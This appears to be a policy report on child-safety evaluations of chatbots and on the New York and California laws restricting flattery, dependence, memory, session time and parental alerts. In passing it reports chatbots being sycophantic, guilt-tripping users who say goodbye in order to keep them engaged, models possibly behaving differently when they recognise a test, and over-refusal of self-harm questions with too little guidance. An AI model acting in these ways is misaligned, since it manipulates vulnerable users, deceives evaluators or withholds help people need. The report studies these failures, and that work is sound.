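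KORA also used 22 checks to inspect each app's settings, privacy policy and reporting tools. The apps did better on these checks than in the conversations, so an audit that reviews only a company's features and documents could overrate an app's safety. The scores for individual risks are rough because, according to KORA's published method, each app had only four conversations per risk, and a single bad reply could change a result considerably.

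Children under 13 have different needs, because an accurate answer can still be unsuitable for an 8-year-old. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. The judge scored replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, suitable language, emotional support and sensible limits. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Adding wording that suggested a child was asking raised scores by about 0.9 points. Stating the child's age raised them by about 1.7 points over the original questions, to above 3.8 for every model.

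When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 84% of the replies about self-harm were refusals that gave too little guidance. Of 65 replies to children whom a relative might be harming, about a quarter suggested a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe. Fewer than a third clearly suggested someone outside the situation, such as a teacher. Advice to tell a trusted adult can send an abused child back to the abuser, although it is good advice for most children.

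### Why the scores don't share a scale

Someone comparing these results might conclude that chatbots fail about half the time, but the tests count different things.

| Test | What it runs on | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | Models | Criteria failed in at least one version of a scenario | 43.3%, or 24.9% with the teen prompt |
| Liao and colleagues | Public products | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | 10% to 93% |
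| KORA | Public apps | Conversations that the judge failed | 47% |
| Arif and colleagues | Models | Average quality from 1 to 5 | 2.74 to 3.31, or above 3.8 with the age stated |
| Belli and colleagues | Models | Four possible ratings in each of five areas | 20 numbers per model and no total |

The same set of conversations can give very different scores, depending on how many harmful behaviors a conversation must contain to be counted. Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful behavior in 47% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations and five or more in 10%. Both figures are valid, but a parent might care about a single dangerous reply, while a regulator comparing products might learn more from repeated ones.

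Results also depend on which model judges the replies. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a test of companions for young children, had several AI models judge the same replies. The judges largely agreed on which replies were better, but GPT-5.4 passed 16% of them, while every other judge passed between 33% and 39%. Liao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their only judge. If it was equally strict there, their failure rates are too high, but their ranking of the products is probably about right.

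Comparisons within one test are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. In SAFE-Teen, the test by Arif and colleagues, and KORA's earlier test of 32 models, every model improved when it was told that the user was young. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports an average rise of 26 percentage points in the KORA test. SAFE-Teen's prompt also contained safety instructions that overlap with its rubric, so its results don't isolate the effect of knowing the age. The other two tests mainly changed whether the model knew the age, so they are better evidence that the information itself helps.

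### What the companies report

Companies publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. In October 2025, after updating ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies had risen from 27% to 93% in its mental health test, from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance, and from 87% to 93% on expressions of self-harm intent. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

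These scores measure something narrower than the outside tests do. An AI model checks each reply and counts it as acceptable if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. A curt reply with a crisis number could pass, but it would lose marks on VERA-MH for failing to ask whether the user was safe. The conversations are also harder than usual, so a score of 93% does not mean that 7% of ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI typically makes the test conversations very long and includes bad replies from earlier models to see whether the new model continues in the same way.

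Anthropic's recent results are more mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says it largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. In its tests, Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to the previous model, but its replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests on all subjects somewhat more often than other recent models did, and that the claude.ai system prompt again helped.

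A fix in the claude.ai system prompt does not automatically protect a teenager who uses the same model through another company's companion app or homework tutor. A law that applies to whoever offers the chatbot makes the right party responsible, but a small operator may not know that the model needs extra instructions.

### What happens in longer conversations

The format of a test matters a lot, and a high score on single messages can give a much too favorable impression of a chatbot. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk. Its score was 86% in simulated conversations with several turns, and 70% when it took over real conversations that older Claude models had handled. The conversations also contained harder situations, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

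Later models have improved. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% on multi-turn suicide and self-harm tests, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had updated its graders, so the 64% probably doesn't mean Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. Two months later, it said its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

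A longer conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply, even if the chatbot's protections don't weaken along the way. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 18% over 20 replies and 63% over 100. To show that protections weaken during a conversation, researchers have to compare replies at different points in it.

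Arif and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated children who asked five questions in a row. The quality of replies fell from turn to turn in most of the weaker models, while the stronger ones stayed fairly stable. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Later replies were worse mostly because they became generic refusals with less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase.

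SAFE-Teen found the opposite problem: chatbots under pressure gave teenagers the diagnosis or advice they had first withheld. These failures need different remedies, because stricter rules might stop a chatbot from giving in but could also make it refuse sooner. None of these tests comes close to reproducing the months of use described in the lawsuits. Even VERA-MH stops at 30 turns and starts each conversation with no memory of the last.

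### What simulated tests can't show

Simulated teenagers may be easier for a chatbot to help than real ones. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH. They found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic (a median score of 3 out of 5) and noted that the users tended to repeat themselves. The researchers had specified how openly each user would disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 37% of the time. If simulated users who should be guarded speak too openly, a chatbot can pass the test without showing that it can detect the hardest cases.

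SAFE-Teen's simulator did better. Clinicians rated its messages "mostly" or "very" realistic in all 12 assessments that the researchers used to choose it. However, no teenagers checked the messages, and a clinician may not know how a 14-year-old writes to a chatbot. Torney's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* describes how the Youth AI Safety Institute instead has its staff and child-safety experts hold the conversations, using accounts set to a particular age. This takes weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results appear.

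AI judges agree with clinicians fairly well. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Bentley and colleagues found an alpha of 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between their main AI judge and the clinicians' consensus. But the four judges they tried caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

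The evidence for SAFE-Teen's judge is weaker. Its alpha was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treat as reliable. That figure comes from 58 ratings where the judge and most clinicians both marked a criterion as applicable, an average of fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria. The judge may be about as good as an individual clinician overall, but the sample is too small to show how accurately it scored indirect suicide risk, the subject of one of the study's most worrying results. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also one of the 18 chatbots tested, so it could have favored its own style of reply.

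SAFE-Teen and VERA-MH send messages to models through developer interfaces, which leave out banners, age checks, parental alerts and other parts of the finished app. These parts can change the result, as Anthropic's system prompt fixes show. Tests of real products include them, but the companies limit automated use and change their apps without notice. A regulator would need both kinds of test, the first to compare models quickly and the second to find out what children encounter.

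Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as one reason for caution about its alignment tests, and warns that finding no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. A company could also train a model on a public benchmark. Belli and colleagues generate new conversations for every run, but acknowledge that developers could still tune a model to the published personas.

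Above all, none of these tests measures whether anyone is safer. The rubrics reflect what experts think will help, and some of their rules have better support than others. Research supports asking directly about suicide, for example. It is less clear that telling a teenager their nightmares might be PTSD does harm, since it could frighten them or persuade them to see a doctor. Researchers could begin to find out by comparing how often people who receive different replies go on to call a helpline or talk to someone they trust. Only the companies have the conversations needed for such a study, and Herlin has asked them to share anonymized usage data with independent researchers.

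## Limits on romance, flattery, dependence and time

Some of the harm that worries parents comes from weeks of friendly messages, none of them dangerous by itself. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told the ABA Journal that companion chatbots flatter users, agree with them, express needs and send presents. California and New York enacted detailed rules against this behavior within seven weeks of each other in 2026.

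### From sexual content to daily limits

Hardly anyone defends sexual conversation between a chatbot and a child, and most state companion laws already restrict it. Romantic role-play with minors has nearly as few defenders. California's SB 243 did not restrict it in 2025, but a year later California and New York both barred it, and OpenAI supported the later California bill.

Nearly every chatbot law also requires some disclosure that the user is talking to AI, so a ban on claiming to be human adds little. Claims to have feelings are harder to forbid, because they are common in ordinary polite speech ("I'm sorry to hear that"). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (March 2026) listed Florida, Massachusetts and New Mexico as examples of states with proposals against this kind of emotional deception.

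Nobody argues publicly that chatbots should encourage children to keep secrets or avoid other people, though legislators took up this problem later than disclosure. A child with an abusive father may be right not to confide in him, so both states' rules refer to an "appropriate adult" and not only to parents.

People agree less about limiting flattery, which ITIF thinks the law should leave alone. They agree even less about limiting memory, which many users find helpful, and about time limits, which restrict good conversations along with bad ones. Reminders to take a break are more popular than time limits. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a bill in the House's KIDS Act package that would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use.

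Technology companies also dispute which children need these limits. CCIA (2026), an industry trade association, asked New York to cover only children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. Rules that vary with age would be sensible, but a cutoff at 13 would have excluded Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who were 13, 14 and 16.

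### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Assembly had passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Under the text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a design feature is unsafe for minors if at any point in a conversation it does one of the following:

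1. suggests that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions
2. states or implies that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. presents something as the chatbot's personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
4. engages in flattery or sycophancy
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
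6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session
7. deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol
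10. encourages the user to keep conversations secret, to self-isolate, or not to seek help from professionals or appropriate adults
11. puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The law applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends this breadth by arguing that teenagers often start with schoolwork and move on to personal matters, and that by then the chatbot feels like a trusted friend. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, and bots that can respond only about customer service, research or technical help.

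An operator may provide the listed features only to users it has determined to be adults. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor but not that they are an adult, so adults in New York will get the children's version until they prove their age.

Banning features avoids having to decide which products are companions, but it comes close to banning companion apps for minors. According to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, New York's 2025 law defined an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering interactions, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The new law forbids most of these behaviors with minors.

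The January draft of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped that rule, which would have made replies awkward while doing little for a child who already knew that the chatbot was a machine. They also extended the draft's ban on flattery, which had applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety, to cover all flattery in the final law.

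The rule on old information is the law's most serious flaw. It restricts using sensitive information about a minor's health and has no exception for safety, though Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep such information (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child.

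The same rule seems to prohibit OpenAI's safety summaries for minors, because they carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. A company could argue that New York's 2025 law, which remains in force, requires a crisis protocol and that the summaries are part of one. A legislative exception would be safer.

### California's rules on manner, memory and time

California's SB 1119 takes a different approach from July 2027. An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviors, so a company that tried hard and failed once has a defense. According to the final text published by CalMatters, the chatbot should not do any of the following with a child:

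- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- use "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to come back often
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
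- encourage the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

The law's ban on sexual material covers "obscene matter", a narrow legal category. Much of the sexual role-play that falls outside it would still break the rule on romance.

Memory is off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The restriction doesn't cover information needed for the child's safety, so a California chatbot could warn about the peanuts. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop old conversations from weakening its safeguards, for example by not recalling earlier talk on risky subjects. Teenagers of this age can also reopen old chats, provided the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. This is a reasonable compromise between memory's usefulness to a student and its risks in a long, despairing conversation.

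Notifications are off by default too. That would stop a tactic described in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, in which apps message inactive users to say "I miss you."

The default time limits are one hour per continuous session and two hours per day. A parent can change them through a linked account, but without a linked account they stay fixed, even for a 17-year-old. The daily limit applies to the combined time on all of one operator's chatbots but not to time on its competitors', so a teenager could spend two hours a day with each of three companies. The law doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session can begin.

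More worryingly, the time limits have no exception for a crisis. A teenager could mention suicidal thoughts for the first time a minute before the daily limit runs out. The operator should at least connect that teenager to a crisis line before closing the chat, and legislators could allow the chat to continue until the teenager is connected.

### Praise, grief and "I love you"

The two laws treat the worst cases alike but differ on many ordinary ones. The table applies their wording to replies a 14-year-old might receive. No court has interpreted either law, so these are only plausible readings.

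| Reply | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| On homework: "Your second paragraph explains the causes clearly." | Probably allowed, if true | Allowed |
| On the same homework: "I think you're the most gifted writer I've ever met." | Prohibited as flattery and as an opinion | Prohibited as excessive |
| After a grandmother's death: "That's a terrible loss. Would you like to tell me about her?" | Probably allowed, since the child raised it | Allowed |
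| After the same death: "My heart is breaking too. You can always come to me." | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| In a short story, one character tells another "I love you." | Allowed | Allowed |
| Playing the child's boyfriend, the chatbot says "I love you." | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Playing a grandfather so that the child can rehearse a school play, the chatbot says "I love you." | Prohibited, read literally | Probably allowed |

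Both laws should still allow accurate praise, but New York's limits how a chatbot can phrase it. A chatbot can offer feedback such as "The argument is clear", but not "I like your argument", because the law forbids personal opinions even when the child asks for one. A homework app that calls itself "your tutor" may also imply a professional relationship. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools, according to Brinsa. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) predicted that an earlier version of the law would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. That seems exaggerated, because a model can learn to explain algebra without giving opinions or calling itself a tutor, but the law gives companies little reason to work on harder cases.

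Comforting a child on the day of a death is easier to allow than comforting them the day after. If the child comes back for help with a history essay, a kind teacher would ask how they are doing. A chatbot in New York that did the same would break two rules, because the question would be unsolicited and would use personal information from an earlier session. The same rules could discourage a chatbot from checking on a suicidal teenager who has changed the subject.

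New York's rule on characters doesn't distinguish between telling a story and playing a part in a relationship. Read literally, the law lets a chatbot play a robot without feelings but not Abraham Lincoln, who was human, or a dragon, which is alive. California's rule concerns romantic interest in the child, so it doesn't restrict most role-play of this kind.

### Defining too much flattery

The Future of Privacy Forum worries about where ordinary responsiveness ends. Its example, which Brinsa also reports, is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could encourage a frightened child to tell a parent as well, but it could also be flattery, and it suggests that the chatbot feels pride.

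Vague wording matters more in New York because the law has no "reasonable measures" defense and applies to behavior "at any point". If 500,000 New York minors each received 20 replies a day from one chatbot, and one reply in 10,000 was flattering, they would receive 1,000 flattering replies a day. If each counted as a separate violation at the maximum penalty of $25,000, the company would owe $25 million a day. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, and the company could argue that a stray sentence is not a "design feature", but its lawyers would still have good reason to prefer a colder chatbot.

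One California draft, according to the California Assembly, called a chatbot "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The draft called it "excessively sycophantic" if the validation was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy.

An investigator would have struggled to apply this definition. They would have needed the company's internal documents to establish its purpose, and an experiment comparing how often people return to measure the effect on engagement. The definition also missed some dangerous replies. If a chatbot agrees with a girl that she should skip meals, the reply is dangerous whether or not she chats longer as a result.

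The final wording, "excessive praise or flattery", is easier to judge from a transcript but covers less. A chatbot can be sycophantic without praising anyone, for example by agreeing with a teenager that all her friends are against her, and California's rule on flattery wouldn't apply. New York's law includes the word "sycophancy" but doesn't define it.

Researchers have a more practical way to test for flattery: they describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each person's side, and see whether it agrees with whoever is asking. A regulator could run hundreds of such pairs and publish how often each product agreed with both sides. The test wouldn't catch every kind of flattery, but it doesn't require guessing what a company intended.

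### Whether the limits reduce dependence

While these bills were pending, staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, especially for children. No study has yet tested the new rules, and most related research involves adults.

The best evidence supports rules that stop chatbots from discouraging breaks. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger kept people there more than enjoyment did. The experiments measured minutes and messages, not dependence, but companies can remove these tactics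 with almost no loss to users.

Rules against chatbots claiming to have feelings have weaker support. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health from a forum for Replika users and found that some dependent users felt responsible for the chatbot's needs and emotions. People who write such posts are not typical users, but the finding suggests that a chatbot that pretends to have feelings could be harder to leave, because users come to believe that leaving would hurt it.

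It is less clear that steering chatbots away from emotional subjects would help. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation in the same four-week trial that linked heavy use to loneliness. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. So a teenager who uses a chatbot only for homework and trivia could still come to depend on it.

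Taking away a relationship with a chatbot can also cause distress. When Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, many users described something like grief, and some said their companion had become a different person. Some children have such relationships, although they should not, and New York's rules take effect on a single day. Companies could explain the change to teenagers in advance and point them to people they can talk to.

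The most common rule requires chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. It may be among the least useful, since most users already know this. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that the reminders could even be harmful. An isolated person who feels that only the chatbot listens may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't human. Someone already suicidal might imagine joining the chatbot in its own world.

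Their argument is a hypothesis, but a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues gives it some support. People felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from untrained people, but learning that a reply came from AI reduced the effect. If a reminder makes a chatbot less comforting, it could loosen an unhealthy attachment or deprive a lonely person of comfort. Researchers could find out which by randomly varying the reminders and asking users a month later about loneliness and time with friends. Until they do, legislators have little basis for choosing between one-hour and three-hour intervals for reminders.

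Reminders to take a break reach few teenagers if they appear only after three hours, and earlier reminders may have little effect. Internal TikTok documents made public through a lawsuit in 2024 showed that a 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could get past it by entering a passcode.

California's limits are stricter because only a parent can lift them, but fixed limits have problems too. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analyzed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data combined adults with children, so the analysis could have missed a drop among minors. Children could also have avoided the rule by borrowing adults' accounts, and they could get around California's age checks the same way. The average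 teenager on ChatGPT would never reach California's two-hour limit, so it mainly protects a small group of heavy users, who are also the most likely to look for another app.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

Developers usually start by defining in writing how supportive replies differ from those that encourage dependence. A supportive reply takes the user's feelings seriously and helps with them. A reply that encourages dependence claims a special bond, competes with friends and family, or makes the user feel guilty for leaving. Developers then collect conversations in which users show attachment and use them in the usual training on scored replies.

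The scores have to measure dependence separately from approval. Suppose "I'll always be here for you" scores 0.8 for approval and 0.5 for encouraging dependence, while "That sounds lonely. Who else could you tell?" scores 0.7 and 0.1. If the developer multiplies the dependence score by a weight *w* and subtracts the result from the approval score, the totals are 0.8 − 0.5*w* and 0.7 − 0.1*w*. The second reply has the higher total only when *w* is above 0.25. With a smaller weight, the developer still trains the chatbot to encourage dependence, despite having a written rule against it.

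OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT to give more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy, and the new version praised bad ideas and validated users' anger. OpenAI released it because early tests with users had looked good, even though some of its expert testers thought the tone was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

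Warmth can also make a model less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models to sound warmer and found in 2025 that their error rates rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were more likely to agree with false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Developers therefore need training examples of replies that are kind but still disagree with the user, such as a reply that comforts a boy after a fight with his mother without agreeing that she hates him.

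Operators can add to this training with a system prompt. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots encouraged dependence much less when they had one. In the prompt, an operator might tell the chatbot to ask about the user's friends, avoid promising to always be available, and let the user say goodbye without being asked another question.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of the tone it wants ChatGPT to take when a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT replies that it is glad the user enjoys their conversations, but that it is there to add to what other people give, not to replace them. Most parents would probably be happy for a child to read this. From January, the word "glad" could make the reply unlawful in New York because it suggests that the chatbot has human emotions. OpenAI could remove that word for minors and keep the advice about other people, though a lonely teenager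 might be less willing to take that advice from a colder chatbot.

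## Alerting parents, trusted contacts and emergency services

A teenager can ignore a chatbot's advice to tell an adult, so some companies contact an adult themselves when their software detects serious danger. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one, so an alert may be the first a parent hears of the problem. Hardly anyone objects to warning a parent whose child is about to be hurt, but it is harder to decide how much danger justifies a warning. California's legislators changed their answer twice in the summer of 2026.

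### What a linked account does

Parental controls usually depend on linking a teenager's account to a parent's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI's controls let parents manage how ChatGPT behaves with their teenager and turn off features such as memory and chat history. Parents also receive a notification if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. Meta lets parents restrict sensitive topics, limit which characters a teenager can talk to and set daily time limits. It also gives them summaries of their teenager's chats. Snap lets parents restrict access to its chatbot, My AI.

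A summary of the topics a teenager discusses with a chatbot reveals more about their ordinary life than an alert does. If a boy asks how to tell his friends he is gay, his question should not trigger an alert, because he is in no danger. A summary could still reveal to his parents that he is gay before he is ready to tell them.

From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require chatbot operators that allow child users to let parents change the default limits on memory, notifications and time. Operators must also let parents block access completely for a child under 16. The law does not require operators to show parents what a child writes.

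These tools work only if a family links its accounts. Pew found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots, but only about half of parents think their teenager does. These figures imply that at least a fifth of teenage users have a parent who doesn't know, and those parents are unlikely to have linked accounts. The share of teenagers without a linked account is probably much higher than a fifth, since many parents who do know will never open the settings.

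SB 1119 may lead more families to link their accounts, partly as a side effect of its time limit. A teenager who wants more than two hours a day needs a parent to change the limit, which the parent can do only through a linked account. Some families will link their accounts for the extra time and get alerts as well. Operators must also promote the parental controls with reminders and tutorials, and by January 2028 they must test whether parents and children can find and use them. The law doesn't require operators to publish how many accounts are linked, which would be the simplest measure of success.

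It also leaves open what happens if a teenager unlinks the account. The strict default limits would presumably return, but the operator would no longer have a parent to alert. The June draft would have required prompt notice to a parent when a child changed or disabled a parental control, but the final law has no such rule.

### How the notice rule changed

Legislators twice rewrote SB 1119's rule on notifying parents between the June 25 draft and the bill's passage on August 31, according to the versions published by CalMatters.

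| Version | What triggers notice to a linked parent | Deadline | Alternative to telling the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 draft | A substantial risk of any "covered harm", including financial and emotional harm | 12 hours | None |
| August draft | The operator knows or should know that the account engaged in conversations related to suicide or self-harm | 12 hours | None |
| Final law | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable | A direct connection to a crisis line |

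The next table shows how the three versions differ by applying them to examples of children with linked accounts. Courts have not interpreted the final law, so the last column is only a plausible reading of it.

| What the child does | June draft | August draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* | No notice | Notice, read literally | No notice |
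| Spends heavily on gifts for a chatbot character | Probably notice, for financial harm | No notice | No notice |
| Sometimes wishes to be dead, but has no plan | Probably notice | Notice | Probably no notice |
| Intends to self-harm tonight | Notice within 12 hours | Notice within 12 hours | Notice or a crisis line |
| Reports a serious self-inflicted injury last week | Notice | Notice | Notice, if practicable |

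The August draft would have produced the most alerts about suicide, many of them triggered by conversations about homework. The June draft covered fewer conversations about suicide but many more kinds of harm, including emotional harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy. The final rule is much narrower than either. Unlike both drafts, it does not let an operator wait until morning to report a threat made at night.

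The biggest change is the alternative in the last column of the first table. The text requires "at least one" of two actions, notifying a parent or giving the child a quick way to connect to 988 or a similar crisis line. An operator can therefore comply by displaying a button that starts a call, even if the child never presses it and no parent hears about the threat. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla and Lecher both describe notice to parents as mandatory, which is stronger than what the text requires.

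### One alert under the final law

Suppose a 15-year-old with a linked account writes late at night that she is going to hurt herself. Under the final text, the operator would go through roughly these steps:

1. It refers her to a crisis service within the chat. This duty applies whatever else the operator does.
2. It determines whether the threat is credible and imminent. The law doesn't require a person to make this decision, so an operator could leave it to software.
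3. If the threat meets that standard, the operator chooses between notifying her parent and connecting her to a crisis line. It may do both.
4. If it prefers to notify the parent, it first has to consider whether the notice would put her at risk of serious harm. If so, it must use the crisis line.
5. If it sends the notice, it must tell her that it is doing so.

The girl should already know that a parent may be notified, because operators must explain this in advance to children with linked accounts. But the law doesn't specify what the message to the parent should contain. It could be a single sentence asking the parent to check on her, or it could quote what she wrote.

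The word "determines" favors an operator with a poor classifier, as it does for crisis referrals in the June draft. The August draft also covered conversations that an operator "should know" about, so an operator that missed an obvious warning could have been at fault.

Under a second duty, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed must notify a parent, if practicable, even if the accounts are not linked. This duty has no exception for a parent who might be dangerous. Its scope is also ambiguous, because the words "based on the child user's conversations" follow the mention of death and self-harm. They could describe how the operator found out or limit the duty to harm that the conversations caused. The second reading would leave the duty with little effect, because few companies would volunteer that their chatbot had caused a child's injury.

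Operators also have a legal reason to connect a child to a crisis line rather than notify a parent. Once an operator notifies a parent of a threat, it must keep any record of conversations that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and those records could become evidence in a lawsuit. If it only connects the child to a crisis line, it doesn't have to keep them unless it learns of a death or serious self-harm.

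None of these duties apply to an operator that bars children. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill on this ground, though the final text still requires such companies to establish users' ages and publish how they do so. The exemption is reasonable for a company that keeps children out, but a 15-year-old who gets past the age check loses the protection of the notice rule and the other duties.

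### Who wanted the change

It is unclear who asked for the weaker rule. Gizmodo reports that the last amendments were made on the Friday before the vote, but it is unknown whether Sam Altman had any part in them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations. A person familiar with the talks told Forlini that they were sometimes intense but could not disclose which points were most contentious.

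The public record shows what companies disliked but does not settle who won the concession. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce complained in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that the bill's provisions on crisis response and parental controls lacked clear standards. The Chamber did not object to notifying parents, but it called severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child" incredibly difficult to interpret. Under the June draft, a substantial risk of that harm would have triggered a notice. TechNet, another trade group, argued that SB 1119 and SB 243 would leave operators with two crisis protocols for the same conversation. The final rule meets part of the Chamber's complaint, since a threat of suicide is easier to define than emotional harm.

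OpenAI's position is less clear. The ballot measure it proposed with Common Sense Media in January would have required alerts to parents in some circumstances, according to Bloomberg Government. When O'Leary announced OpenAI's support for SB 1119 in August, the requirements the company strongly supported included crisis resources and tools for parents, but not alerts to parents. O'Leary also mentioned that OpenAI already notifies parents in high-risk situations, so the company apparently did not object to sending alerts, but it may have preferred to decide for itself when to send them.

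Others besides companies had reason to want changes. The exception for notices that could endanger a child responds to a concern about abusive homes, and legislators may have added it for that reason alone. It does little for companies, which would have to investigate families they have never met.

### The case for telling parents

Unlike a chatbot, a parent can sit with a child through the night, make the home safer and drive to a hospital. The danger may pass within hours, so it matters that the parent is already there.

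A crisis line helps only if the child is willing to use it, but an alert still works when the child refuses all other help. The main weakness of California's final rule is that an operator can comply by providing a button, and the children in most danger may be the least likely to press it.

Parents also have their own claim to be told. They are responsible for their child's medical care, and they may know about an earlier suicide attempt or a recent loss that never came up in the chat. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to them. A rule that let a company withhold its knowledge of imminent danger from a capable, loving parent would be hard to defend to such a family.

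### The case for confidentiality

Opponents of mandatory alerts argue that teenagers will say less if they expect a parent to find out. Mock and colleagues cite research on adolescents' fear of disclosure that supports this argument, and California's rule on consent to counseling already makes some allowance for the concern. A counselor can also ask a child what would happen at home before deciding whom to tell, while a company's reviewer usually has only the text of the conversation.

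A rough calculation shows how many teenagers would have to stop confiding in a chatbot to cancel out the benefit of alerts. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in serious danger would confide in a chatbot that kept their secret, and a referral alone would lead 20% of them, or 200, to get help. Now suppose that alerts lead to help for 50% of those who still confide, but some of the 1,000 stay silent and get no help. If 60% stay silent, 400 still confide and 200 of them get help, the same number as with referrals alone. Alerts therefore help more teenagers only if fewer than 60% stay silent. If alerts lead to help in only 25% of cases, that limit falls to 20%.

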